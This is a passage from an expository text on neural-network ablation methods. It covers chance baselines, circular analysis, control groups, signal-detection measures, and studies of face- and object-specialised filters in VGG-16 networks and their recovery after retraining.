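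The method still takes a lot of computation. Dixit and colleagues needed almost nine days on one graphics processor to sample 1,000 orderings of the 256 "experts", or specialised subnetworks, in the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Shapley values also shrink as redundancy increases. If ten identical units together account for 40 points, each gets 4, and a lone unit worth 5 ranks above all of them. The average includes many badly damaged networks, whose behaviour may have little to do with how the intact one works.

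### Clustering

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) clustered units into groups before ablating any. They treated a network as a graph with one node per unit, and linked units either by the size of the weights between them or by how closely their activity was correlated. Spectral clustering then divided the graph into 16 or 32 groups with strong internal links. The researchers split these groups by layer and compared each resulting cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

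They measured a cluster's importance by how much overall accuracy dropped without it. Their main lesion-based measure of coherence was the range of accuracy drops across classes, the largest minus the smallest. This range would be wide for a cluster that served a few classes and zero for one that served all classes equally.

In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the clusters were important but did not specialise in particular classes. Hod and colleagues combined the comparisons into a statistic that averages 0.98 if clusters are no different from random groups. Depending on the clustering method, the statistic was between 1.66 and 2.54 for importance and between 0.49 and 0.70 for the range of drops across classes. Removing a cluster tended to do more damage than removing a random group, and to spread it more evenly over the classes. In a ResNet18, unusually many clusters were highly important,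 but the typical cluster did slightly less damage than a random group.

In another test, some images strongly excited whole clusters at once, so the units in a cluster may detect related visual features that many classes share. This would fit the wheel and trade-sign units, whose effects followed features rather than single classes.

Clustering by weights takes little computation because it needs no images until the ablations begin. Each cluster then requires 20 ablations, including the random controls. But the method ignores the sign of each weight, so it can put a unit in the same cluster as one that suppresses it. It also does not identify what a cluster does. Hod and colleagues recommend it as a way to find groups worth investigating.

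### Whether decodable units are the ones that matter

Researchers often choose units with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the units' outputs. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether removing the groups that probes favour does the most harm. They used AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. For each class, they divided the units in every layer into 16 equal groups, first by how much more strongly the units responded to that class than to others, then by their overall activity.

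Researchers trained a probe on each group of units and then set the group's outputs to zero. They measured damage by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes. Probes did best on units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other images. Removing the units that responded much less had no effect on recognition of the class. Among the groups that responded much more, removing the most active one did by far the most damage, and removing any of the others often did little. This pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In the other two networks, several other groups also mattered.

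The size of the effect varied greatly between classes. In AlexNet, removing one group from the third convolutional layer lowered the correct class's rank by nearly 300 places for bookcases, but removing a group never lowered it by more than 60 for juncos, a kind of bird. If the correct class started in first place, a fall of six places and a fall of 300 both count as errors under top-5 accuracy, so these figures exaggerate some differences between groups.

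Hayne and colleagues conclude that decoding is only weakly related to what the network uses. That is fair for the groups that responded strongly to the class but could be silenced without harm. The result for units that respond less to the class is harder to interpret, because setting a barely active unit to zero changes almost nothing. Such units may still help the network reject images of other classes, as a wheel channel would if it counted as evidence against "dogsled". To test this, one would need to count false alarms on the other classes as well as misses on the chosen one.

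## Checking that a category deficit is real

When any unit in a network with 1,000 classes is silenced, some class will have the largest drop in accuracy. That class may have depended on the unit, but it may also have dropped most by chance, because any kind of damage to the network affects it, or because the network now gives its label less often. Each explanation requires a different check.

### The largest drop to expect by chance

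ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so one image is worth 2 points of class accuracy. Suppose that silencing a unit with no specific role turns 2 per cent of images from right to wrong and another 2 per cent from wrong to right, regardless of class. On average a class loses one image and gains one, but by chance a few classes will lose five and gain none, which lowers their accuracy by 10 points.

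Let f be the share of images that change in each direction and n the number of images per class. Each image then contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the count, with a variance of 2f, and the class accuracy drop has a standard deviation of

s = √(2f/n)

For ImageNet this is √(0.04/50), or 2.8 points. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so the worst-hit class should lose about 9 points. (Drops on 50 images come in steps of 2 points, so the figure will usually be 8, 10 or 12.)

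| Test images | Images per class | Classes | Standard deviation | Largest drop by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50 | 1,000 | 2.8 points | About 9 points |
| Places | 200 | 365 | 1.4 points | About 4 points |
| Places, if smaller | 100 | 365 | 2.0 points | About 6 points |
| MNIST digits | About 1,000 | 10 | 0.6 points | About 1 point |

Places has two rows because Zhou and colleagues give 200 validation images per class and Bau and colleagues give 100.

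Zhou and colleagues measured losses of 50 points for waterfalls, 23 for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms, all well beyond what chance would produce. Even with 100 images per class, a 23-point drop could arise by chance only if the ablation switched about 30 per cent of all images from correctly to incorrectly classified, and about as many the other way. For more than half of the fifth-layer channels, ablation lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, which is also more than chance would explain. Across all 256 channels and 365 classes, the single largest drop due to chance should be about 7 points with 200 images per class, or about 10 with 100. On ImageNet, however, a 10-point drop in the worst class would not be evidence of a real deficit.

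Chance can raise a category's accuracy by as much as it can lower it. That may be why Zhou and colleagues could find no meaning in the slight improvements they saw in some classes. In the small digit network of Meyes and colleagues, removing unit 3 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, which is too much to be chance, but the 0.45-point gain from removing unit 10 could be chance.

The figure of 2 per cent is a guess, but a plausible one. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) stored the weights of trained ImageNet networks at lower precision. Average accuracy fell only from 76.68 to 76.65 per cent, yet the networks' most common answer changed on 2,019 of the 50,000 test images, or about 4 per cent. Some of those changes must have been from one wrong answer to another. In a real study, the researcher can count the flips instead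 of guessing. The formula also treats images as independent. If an ablation slightly lowers one class's score on every image, several borderline images can become misclassified together, and the true spread will be wider than s.

### Choosing and measuring on the same images

A researcher who picks the worst-hit class and then reports its drop on the same images will tend to overstate the drop, because chance variation in those images helped determine which class was picked. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. To show how badly it can distort results, they ran a standard brain-scan analysis on random numbers. The analysis used all the data to choose voxels (small volumes of the scan) whose activity differed between conditions, then trained a classifier on half the data and tested it on the other half. The classifier's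 accuracy was above 90 per cent, where chance was 50.

Splitting the data did not make the test independent, because Kriegeskorte and colleagues had already used the test half to choose voxels. When they chose voxels without it, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On real scans, the classifier could no longer identify which task people were doing, but it still identified the category of object they saw about 75 per cent of the time. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues do not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

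The solution is to select units or classes on one set of images and measure the deficit on another. Suppose a researcher splits ImageNet's 50 validation images per class in half and silences a unit that has no specific role. In the first half, the worst class will probably lose three or four correct answers out of 25, or 12 to 16 points of accuracy. In the second half, the same class should lose none on average. A drop that appears in both halves is real for that network, and the second half gives an unbiased estimate of its size. Ranking units on training images, as Bau and colleagues did, is better still because there are far more of them.

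Greedy search has the greatest need for separate images for choosing units and measuring their effect, because it repeats the selection at every step. If removing any one of 256 units makes 2 per cent of images newly wrong and another 2 per cent newly right, the unit that looks most harmful on 200 images of a class should lower that class's accuracy by about 4 points by chance alone. Five steps could therefore inflate the measured loss by as much as 20 points. Zhou and colleagues reported an average loss of 28 points after removing five units, and they describe no separate images for choosing the units, so selection could account for a good part of that loss. Their comparison with randomly chosen units does not rule this out, because they did not pick those units for their effect. The single-unit results are much more reliable, because one round of selection can add only a few points to a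 drop of 23 or 50.

Sorting classes by their intact accuracy causes a related error. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment, and afterwards the quiet neurons seem to speed up and the active ones seem to slow down. In a network, suppose an ablation makes 4 per cent of right answers wrong and 4 per cent of wrong answers right. A class that starts at 90 per cent accuracy loses 3.6 points and gains 0.4, while a class that starts at 10 per cent loses 0.4 and gains 3.6. The ablation seems to harm easy classes and help hard ones, although it flips answers at the same rate in both.

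Testing only on images that the intact network classified correctly is worse than testing on all images, because accuracy can then only fall. If the intact network is right on 50 per cent of the images in each class, and ablation changes 2 per cent of each class from right to wrong and another 2 per cent from wrong to right, accuracy on all images stays the same. The restricted test would still show a 4-point drop in every class.

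### Control groups

Even a real drop may depend little on which units were silenced. To check, a researcher silences other units that resemble the chosen ones in every respect except the supposed specialisation.

| Match the control units on | To rule out that |
|---|---|
| Number | Losing this many units would harm the category whichever they were |
| Layer | Any damage at this depth would harm the category |
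| Average activity | The chosen units matter only because they are often active, so that zeroing them changes more |
| Weight size | The chosen units matter only because they have a strong influence on later layers |

Random control groups should match the chosen units at least in number and layer. They should also match in activity, because silencing a unit that is nearly always at zero has little effect, and a control group full of such units would make the deficit from the chosen units look large by comparison. Weights should match too, since larger weights went with more damage in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The researcher should match activity over all images rather than over the category in question, because controls that responded to faces as strongly as the chosen face units would be face units too.

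If k of B control groups do at least as much damage as the chosen group, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

Hod and colleagues used 19 controls for each cluster of units, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.05, which is too large to single out one cluster among dozens. They therefore combined the ranks of all the clusters in a network into one test, then corrected for the number of tests they ran.

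They also reported effect sizes, which can disagree with the test statistics. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, one way of clustering gave a statistic of 2.12 for the range of damage across classes, compared with 0.98 expected for random groups. This meant that more clusters than expected had an unusually wide range. Yet the typical cluster's range was only about a quarter as wide as a random group's. A few clusters may have been specialised, but most were not.

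Controls also show which classes are fragile. In the random ablations by Meyes and colleagues, some classes lost more accuracy than others, and how easily the classes could be told apart did not directly explain the difference. Hooker and colleagues also saw uneven damage when they pruned networks by removing the smallest weights, regardless of class. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy by less than a percentage point, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes changed significantly more or less than the average.

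A damage profile therefore needs a baseline for each class. If m(c) is the average drop on class c over the control ablations and s(c) is its standard deviation, the adjusted drop is

z_u(c) = (d_u(c) − m(c))/s(c)

Suppose silencing a unit lowers accuracy by 14 points on ladles and 12 points on zebras. The control ablations lower accuracy on ladles by an average of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 4, and on zebras by an average of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2. The adjusted drops are (14 − 10)/4 = 1.0 for ladles and (12 − 1)/2 = 5.5 for zebras, so the unit is involved in recognizing zebras but probably has no special role in recognizing ladles.

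Other controls change something besides the choice of units. Zhou and colleagues' random rotation tests whether single units matter more than arbitrary mixtures of them. Another control divides the classes arbitrarily into two "tasks", which should yield no segregation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the entire analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests found "active" voxels. Using random weights is a good control for any step that picks units by their responses, since untrained networks also contain units that respond more to faces than to objects. It is a poor control for the ablation itself, because an untrained classifier has almost no accuracy to lose.

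### Lost information and shifted labels

Class accuracy counts only hits, meaning images of the class that the network labels correctly. It ignores false alarms, where the network gives the class's label to something else. Two very different ablations can therefore produce the same class accuracy drop. In this invented case, a network sees 100 bedrooms and 100 other rooms:

| | Bedrooms called "bedroom" | Other rooms called "bedroom" | Informedness | d′ |
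|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 80 | 20 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Ablation that destroys information | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation that shifts the label | 50 | 5 | 0.45 | 1.6 |

Both ablations reduce bedroom accuracy by 30 points. After the first, the network applies the label "bedroom" equally often to bedrooms and other rooms, so the label no longer distinguishes them. After the second, the network can still tell bedrooms from other rooms but applies the label less often.

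Informedness, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, distinguishes the two but still falls somewhat when only the label shifts. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is designed to stay constant in that case. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. The measure assumes that the evidence for "bedroom" is normally distributed with the same spread in both kinds of room.

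The researcher can also test for a shift directly, without this assumption, by adding a constant to the ablated network's "bedroom" score, choosing its value on separate images, and measuring hits and false alarms again. If both return to their levels before ablation, the ablated network still had the information it needed to tell bedrooms from other rooms. The shift is a real effect of the ablation, but it isn't evidence that the unit helped to make that distinction.

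Lusch, Weholt and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries*, ran into an extreme case. They set random fractions of a digit network's weights to zero and recorded which digits it confused. With 20 per cent of the weights gone, it overused the labels 0, 4 and 9. With 40 per cent gone, from a fresh random draw, it favoured 1 and 6. With all of them gone, it called every image a 1. Accuracy on the digit 1 was then perfect, although nothing about the image could reach the output. (They had left the biases alone, and the label 1 presumably had the largest.)

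Their face network failed differently. It classified two photographs as the same person if its internal descriptions of them were close enough, and with enough damage it classified every pair that way. Lusch and colleagues note that a stricter threshold would not have helped in their example, because the two photographs of George W. Bush were no longer closer to each other than to photographs of other people. In that case the network had lost the information needed to match them, rather than just shifting its labels.

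The balanced test that Bau and colleagues used for ski resorts counts both misses and false alarms, which strengthens their finding that the top 20 units were nearly sufficient. The test is less informative about the opposite ablation, in which silencing those 20 units lowered accuracy to 53.5 per cent. A network choosing among 365 labels seldom calls anything else a ski resort. If the test used the network's top-scoring label, 53.5 per cent could mean that it recognised 7 per cent of ski resorts and made no false alarms. Silencing the units might have destroyed the information, or it might have lowered the ski-resort score so far that another label nearly always won. Adding a constant to the ski-resort score would distinguish between these explanations.

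False alarm figures also need a stated denominator. Gale and colleagues describe an AlexNet unit that responds to monarch butterflies with an informedness of 0.82 and a false alarm rate above 99 per cent. An informedness of 0.82 is possible only if at most 18 per cent of the other images exceed the threshold, so the 99 per cent must be the share of above-threshold images that show something else. Both figures can be true because other images vastly outnumber those of monarchs, but a reader who takes the 99 per cent for the share of other images that exceed the threshold will badly misjudge the unit.

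### Other networks and other images

A researcher can establish what a unit does in one trained network by testing it on thousands of images. But that network is only one observation of what training produces. To show that training tends to produce such units, the researcher has to train the same design several times from different random starting weights, or seeds.

Unit numbers don't correspond between networks trained from different seeds. The bed unit was number 115 in its layer, but channel 115 of another AlexNet may respond to anything. A replication with new seeds can therefore only test a statement about the network, such as "ablating some channel in this layer lowers bedroom accuracy by at least 10 points", or a rule for finding units. Zhou and colleagues tested a rule of this kind. They trained five AlexNets, used units from three of them to fit a prediction of which class an ablation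 would harm most, and tested it on units from the other two.

Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks for each level of pruning. For every class, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, then compared this difference between the pruned and unpruned networks. It differed at p ≤ 0.05 for 637 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes when 90 per cent of the weights were removed, and for 58 after the reduction in precision described earlier. Since 1,000 tests at that level should give about 50 false positives, those 58 are no evidence that the change in precision affected any particular class.

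The damage also depends on which photographs represent a class. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine ImageNet images, including some on which pruning had changed the networks' most common answer. Of the images whose answer had changed, 59 per cent showed several objects, compared with 40 per cent of the others. People judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20 per cent of the changed images and 9 per cent of the others. A fine distinction, such as between a cradle and a bassinet, was needed for 44 per cent of the changed images and 9 per cent of the others. A class with many such photographs will have many borderline answers, and almost any ablation will disturb them. Before concluding that a unit is specialised for recognising cradles, a researcher should repeat the test on new, clearly labelled photographs that each show a single cradle.

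### Predictions that could fail

People are good at finding a theme in any short list. If silencing a unit lowers accuracy most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, someone who has just looked at the images that most activate the unit will soon think of lettering. That may be correct, but three other classes might have suggested a different theme just as quickly.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that much work on single units has this weakness, and they show how to improve a hypothesis in stages. They begin with the claim that "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, which no experiment could refute because "foundation" has no definite meaning. A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist. That prediction could turn out false, but finding the neurons would reveal little about whether the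 network uses them. The next version predicts that ablating them will lower test accuracy, which is at least a causal claim.

The strongest ablation hypotheses predict where the damage will occur and how large it will be, so an experiment can favour one account over its rival. If the network depends on single neurons that are selective for curves, silencing one should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity. If the network depends instead on combinations of neurons, removing a curve-selective combination should do more damage than removing any single neuron.

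Leavitt and Morcos say that this version separates necessity from sufficiency. That seems overstated, since both experiments remove activity and neither tests whether what remains is enough. The comparison also needs some of the precautions above. There are infinitely many combinations, so the best one has an advantage unless the researcher chooses it using separate images. Still, a prediction like this is far better than a search for themes after the fact, and making it takes almost no effort.

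Before ablating the wheel unit, a researcher could look only at the images that activate it and write down the three ImageNet classes that should lose the most accuracy, along with some that should lose none. There are about 166 million ways to choose three classes from 1,000, so naming the right three would be extremely unlikely to happen by luck, and even one correct name would be hard to explain that way. If accuracy held steady for bicycles and carts but fell 20 points for spaniels, the researcher would have to give up the description "needed for wheeled things", whatever images activate the unit.

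### What a report should state

- What counts as a unit, which layer it is in, what value replaced its output and at what point in the computation.
- How many units, groups and classes the researcher tested, including those that showed nothing.
- How many test images each class has, how many answers changed in each direction, and the largest drop to expect by chance.
- Which images served to choose the units and classes, and which served to measure the damage.
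- The full damage profile, beside the profiles of control groups matched for number, layer, activity and weight size.
- Hits and false alarms for the affected classes, with the denominator of each rate.
- How many separately trained networks showed the effect, out of how many.
- What the researcher predicted before silencing anything, and what result would have counted against it.

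## Finding units by the damage they cause: networks trained on faces and objects

A network that learns to recognise both faces and objects can use the same filters for both tasks or develop separate filters for each. Dobs, Kell and colleagues found in *Why Are Face and Object Processing Segregated in the Human Brain?* (2019) that accuracy alone cannot show which has happened. They trained VGG-16 networks to identify 1,000 people, to sort photographs into 600 object categories, or to do both, with 300,000 training images for each task.

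The two tasks seemed to need different features. Dobs and colleagues froze each single-task network and used the activity just before its output layer to train a simple classifier to distinguish ten new people or ten new object categories. Chance accuracy was 10 per cent.

| | New object categories | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on objects | 88% | 65% |
| Network trained on faces | 50% | 100% |

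Yet a network that shared every layer except the last did almost as well on both tasks as networks trained on only one. It scored 93.99 per cent on faces, against 94.60 for the network trained only on faces, and 55.37 per cent on objects, against 57.22 for the network trained only on objects. Either the two tasks could use the same features after all, or the filters had become divided between the tasks during training, although nothing in the training required it. Ablation can distinguish these explanations, because silencing a shared filter should harm both tasks.

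### Ranking filters by damage

In their 2022 study, Dobs and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on 1,714 face identities and 423 object categories together, then worked through its layers as follows:

1. Silence one filter, measure the loss on a batch of faces and on a batch of objects, and restore the filter. Repeat for every filter in the layer.
2. Put the few filters whose removal most increased the face loss at the top of a face ranking. Keep them silenced, test the remaining filters again, and add the next few. Make a separate object ranking in the same way.
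3. Silence the top 20 per cent of the face ranking and measure performance on both tasks, using separate images. Restore those filters and do the same with the object ranking.

The loss is a better measure than accuracy for the first two steps. It changes whenever the probability of the correct answer changes, whereas accuracy on a small batch changes only when an answer becomes right or wrong. Adding filters in small groups saves computation. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters, so choosing the top 102 one at a time would take about 47,000 ablations, each on a batch from the task. Choosing them in groups of ten, for example, would take about 5,000. But a group can contain filters whose effects overlap. If the network needs two filters together, silencing either one looks harmful, so both may enter the ranking in the same round even though silencing the second adds no further damage.

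This procedure does not force the two rankings to differ. A filter that both tasks need would rank near the top of both, and if most filters were like that, silencing either set would impair face and object recognition about equally. The procedure also does not measure what the filters respond to, so it can find a filter that face recognition needs even if faces do not activate it especially strongly.

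### Two sets of filters

In the later layers, silencing the face filters harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and silencing the object filters did the reverse, which is a double dissociation. The task segregation index rose with depth, staying above 1/3 (about twice as much damage to the target task as to the other) from the sixth convolutional layer onwards and reaching 0.75 at the thirteenth and last layer.

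An average of 0.75 limits how far apart the two scores can be. As long as neither ablation improves performance on either task, neither score can exceed 1, so the lower one must be at least 0.5. Each ablation therefore did at least three times as much damage to its target task as to the other. By the same reasoning, an index above 2/3 in other studies guarantees that both scores are above 1/3, while a lower index does not.

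The damage was also large. In the same network, Miao and Dobs report that silencing the object filters in the last convolutional layer cut object accuracy from 52.34 to 21.19 per cent, a 60 per cent loss relative to the original level. Silencing the face filters cut face accuracy by 67 per cent on the same measure. If each ablation scored exactly 0.75, the proportional loss on the other task would be a seventh as large, which gives an estimated drop of about 5 points on objects and 8 on faces.

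Even with its face filters silenced, the network still picked the right person out of 1,714 about 30 per cent of the time, roughly 500 times as often as it would by guessing. Some of this remaining ability may come from face filters that just missed the 20 per cent cut, and some from filters that serve both tasks. The index cannot separate these two sources because it describes only the filters at the top of each ranking.

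### Controls for the method and the photographs

A procedure that picks the filters whose removal most harms each of two tasks might find some segregation whatever the tasks were. Dobs and colleagues therefore applied it to randomly defined tasks and got an index of 0.01, as expected if the procedure itself adds no segregation. Recognizing two random collections of categories requires much the same features, so the filters that matter most for one also matter most for the other.

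The random-task control does not rule out the possibility that filters specialised in a style of photograph. The faces came from VGGFace2 and the objects from ImageNet, and the two collections differ in framing and background as well as in subject, so filters could have specialised in one collection's style. Dobs and colleagues ran a further control for the use of two datasets, and they still attribute the separation to the demands of the tasks. A repeat of the study with other categories would need a similar control, such as training a network on similar object categories from two different collections. If the filters separated about as much as they do for faces and objects, the photographs rather than the tasks could explain the result.

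Dobs and colleagues also tried ranking filters by response selectivity, which was less informative than ranking them by damage. Lado and Dobs later found a possible reason in the same network. Three of their four response measures (d′, a t-test and a rank-sum test) ranked the face-selective filters similarly, but this ranking was unlike the one from silencing them. The fourth, a ratio of responses to faces and to other images, came closer to the silencing ranking but still didn't match it very closely. Agreement between several response measures is therefore weak evidence that they identify the filters the network needs, since they may all miss the same ones.

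### Food, cars and the reason for separation

Dobs and colleagues also found some segregation in networks trained on objects and either food or cars. The third column of the table converts each index into a damage ratio, assuming that the two ablations scored the same. The fourth gives the lowest possible score for either ablation if neither task improved.

| Tasks | Segregation index | Damage to target task relative to the other | Lowest possible single score |
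|---|---|---|---|
| Food and objects | 0.80 | 9 to 1 | 0.60 |
| Faces and objects | 0.75 | 7 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Cars and objects | 0.56 | 3.5 to 1 | 0.12 |
| Random tasks | 0.01 | About 1 to 1 | −0.98 |

Food and faces are clear cases of double dissociation. The index for cars could in principle come from one very selective ablation and one that damaged both tasks almost equally, so a reader would need to see the two scores separately to judge that case.

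The result for cars is a problem for using these networks to explain the brain. The research was motivated partly by the fact that the human cortex has regions specialised for faces but apparently none for cars. If brains separated every pair of tasks that networks separate, cars should have scored close to zero, but they did not. Perhaps a brain develops a region only for categories whose members nearly everyone needs to tell apart, and few people spend as much time on cars as the network did. Food fits that idea better, and researchers have since reported food-selective responses in the brain. Dobs and colleagues present the extension from networks to brains as a conjecture.

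It is less clear why training separates the tasks at all. Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2015) offer one explanation in *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex*. To recognise an object from many viewpoints, a visual system has to learn how the object's appearance changes as it turns. What it learns from one object helps with another only if the two change in similar ways. Faces all change in much the same way, so experience with some faces helps with new faces but not with chairs. On this account, the best system has a separate part for each group of objects that change in similar ways.

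Dobs and colleagues do not think this readily explains their result for faces. Food seems even harder to explain this way, because it had the highest index of all, yet a bowl of soup and a slice of cake have no common shape and change quite differently as the viewpoint moves. Similar materials, colours or textures might explain the food result better, or the separation might depend on how the task divides up the images rather than on how the objects move.

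Dobs and colleagues also acknowledge that a shared solution may exist even though their networks did not learn one. Training finds one set of filters that works, and other sets might work as well. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) describes a model that learned to identify faces, bodies and objects in a single internal space and seems to combine segregated and shared processing. Activity for the three tasks separated along the first three principal components, the directions in which the activity varied most, but the tasks shared features in the remaining dimensions. This evidence comes from analysing the model's activity rather than from silencing parts of it. If such sharing is common, a network with a high segregation index could still do a good deal of shared processing that the top 20 per cent of filters do not reveal.

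### Whether car expertise uses face filters

Identifying people requires fine distinctions, so the "face" filters could be filters for fine distinctions of any kind. Psychologists have long debated the same question about the human brain. According to the expertise hypothesis, the brain mechanisms that seem specialized for faces are general-purpose, and someone who becomes an expert on cars uses them to tell cars apart.

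Researchers can test the expertise hypothesis in networks because they can control exactly what a network has learned before it is trained on cars. If the hypothesis is right, training on faces should prepare a network well for learning to tell cars apart, and silencing its face filters should then harm car recognition. Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023), in *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*, examined whether car expertise draws on face filters, using the same general approach as the 2022 study. They found that networks optimised for generic object categories were a better foundation for expert discrimination than networks optimised for faces.

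This is good evidence against the idea that face features are the right features for any fine distinction, and it fits the 2019 results, in which the face-trained network was the worse of the two at object categories. It also makes it less likely that the double dissociation only separates fine distinctions from coarse ones. But the 0.56 for cars suggests that the kind of judgement matters somewhat, because the network learned partly separate filters for cars even though they are objects.

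Kanwisher and colleagues call the expertise hypothesis computationally implausible. That is a claim about what would work well, and brains do not always use the best available solution. A person could use face machinery to recognise cars for some other reason, such as a habit of looking closely at individual examples, even if object machinery would be a better starting point. The network result makes this explanation less attractive but cannot exclude it.

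### What retraining restores

Silencing a filter shows whether a network currently depends on it. To test whether the network could learn to do without its specialised filters, Miao and Dobs retrained the VGG-16 from the 2022 study, using the same images and training method. In some runs they silenced those filters only at the start of retraining, so that the filters could recover, and in others they kept them silenced throughout.

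Miao and Dobs print the original drop in face accuracy, from 92.54 to 30.45 per cent, as 59.80 points. Subtraction gives 62.09, so either the difference or one of the accuracies must be wrong, but the discrepancy is too small to affect their argument. Retraining made up for the loss in every case where it included the face task:

| Filters silenced in the last convolutional layer | Retrained on | Result |
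|---|---|---|
| Face filters, at the start only | Faces | Face accuracy recovered fully, but object accuracy fell |
| Face filters, at the start only | Both tasks | Both recovered |
| Face filters, throughout | Both tasks | Both recovered |
| Face and object filters, throughout | Both tasks | Both recovered |

The last row is the most surprising because the filters left after removing both sets were enough for both tasks, given further training. The two sets together make up at most 204 of the layer's 512 filters, so at least 308 remained, and these had previously contributed less to either task.

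After retraining, face accuracy was sometimes higher than in the original network. Miao and Dobs gave the original no extra training, so the gain might have come from the retraining itself rather than from removing the face filters. A better comparison would be an undamaged network with the same extra training.

In the first row, object accuracy fell even though no one had silenced the object filters, because retraining on faces alone changed weights that object recognition relied on. A researcher who retrains a damaged network therefore has to keep testing the tasks that the ablation spared.

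### What recovery means for necessity

Miao and Dobs write that the specialised filters are "not strictly necessary", which is true of what the network can learn but not of the original network. Lesion studies usually assume that a damaged system works like the intact one minus the damaged part. That assumption fails after retraining, because the weights elsewhere in the network have changed.

Recovery also differs from redundancy. If another filter already carries the same signal, performance holds up as soon as the first is removed. Here performance collapsed and returned only after the network was retrained on labelled images. The other filters in the layer could be trained to support face recognition, but they did not support it well enough beforehand.

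Only one layer was damaged, which probably made recovery easier. Face and object processing had begun to separate by the sixth convolutional layer, and the silenced filters were in the thirteenth. Earlier layers may already have done much of the processing needed to tell faces apart, leaving the network only the last step to relearn. Miao and Dobs suggest silencing face filters across several layers to find the limits of recovery. If a network still recovered fully after losing its face filters from the sixth layer onwards, that would be much stronger evidence that it can rebuild the whole process.

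Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, distinguish two ways a damaged brain may recover. It may use what remains of the damaged system or, after extensive damage, rely on other structures that can produce the same output, a property called degeneracy. Either could have happened in the network. The replacement filters may have already helped a little with faces and ranked just below the top 20 per cent, or they may have had little to do with faces before.

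Miao and Dobs tried to narrow this down by silencing the original filters again after retraining. When they had silenced filters only at the start, the object filters mostly returned to their original function. The face filters did so more fully when the network was retrained on both tasks than when it was retrained on faces alone. This makes sense because a network retrained only on faces can use any of its filters for them, while one that needs filters for both tasks apparently still benefits from the original division.

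The evidence is weaker for networks whose face filters stayed silenced. Miao and Dobs conclude that face recognition had not moved into the object filters in these networks, because silencing those filters harmed object recognition about as much as it had originally. But this shows only that the object filters still supported object recognition. To find out whether they had also begun to process faces, a researcher would need to know how much silencing them harmed face recognition. The full recovery with both sets silenced is better evidence, since it shows that the network can recover without using the object filters for faces.

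Miao and Dobs did not identify the filters that took over, but repeating the original procedure on the recovered network could show whether they are new specialists or part of a more distributed solution. One would rank the filters by the damage their removal causes, silence the new top 20 per cent for each task and recalculate the index. A value near 0.75 would mean that training had produced a second set of specialists, which would suggest that the task strongly favours specialisation even though no particular filter is indispensable. If the value were near zero, the first set of specialists would have been just one convenient solution among others.

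Brains do not typically recover fully. Liu and Behrmann (2017) reviewed 46 patients who had lost part of the visual cortex early in life through damage or surgery, and most of the children showed limited recovery over time. Their deficits also affected at least two of the three categories of faces, objects and words. Miao and Dobs expect that the capacity to reorganise may decline as a brain develops. By contrast, they could retrain every layer of their network with as many labelled photographs as before.

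### Whether the result depends on two tasks

Dobs and colleagues describe the segregation as spontaneous because nothing in the network's design assigned filters to faces or objects. But they chose the tasks, and they trained the network to name 1,714 people by correcting its errors. The experiment shows that separate filters develop when a network must both identify people and categorise objects, but it cannot show that they would develop in a network that merely saw faces among other things.

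The obvious test is to repeat the ablations in a network trained only on objects, but such a network has no outputs for people's identities. Without them, we can't measure face-identification accuracy or compute the loss on a batch of faces, which the ranking procedure depends on.

A researcher can add the missing task by training a classifier on the network's frozen activity. In the 2019 study, this gave 65 per cent accuracy on ten people, well above chance, so an object network contains some information about identity. The researcher could then silence filters and measure how the classifier's accuracy changes. The result would depend on whether the classifier was retrained after each ablation. Keeping the original classifier tests which filters it relies on, while retraining it tests whether the remaining filters still contain information about identity. Neither test shows that the object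 network itself used that information to recognise objects.

Another option is a coarser task, such as telling faces from other kinds of picture. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports such a test in Topo-Omni, a model whose units lie on a sheet so that similar ones can cluster together. Suppressing the top 10 per cent of the face-selective units in its vision encoder made it worse at identifying pictures as faces. Suppressing the regions selective for bodies, scenes or objects barely affected this ability. This suggests that a model can show a selective face deficit without having separate outputs for hundreds of individual people. However, recognising that a picture shows a face is much easier than recognising whose face it is, and the two abilities could depend on different units.

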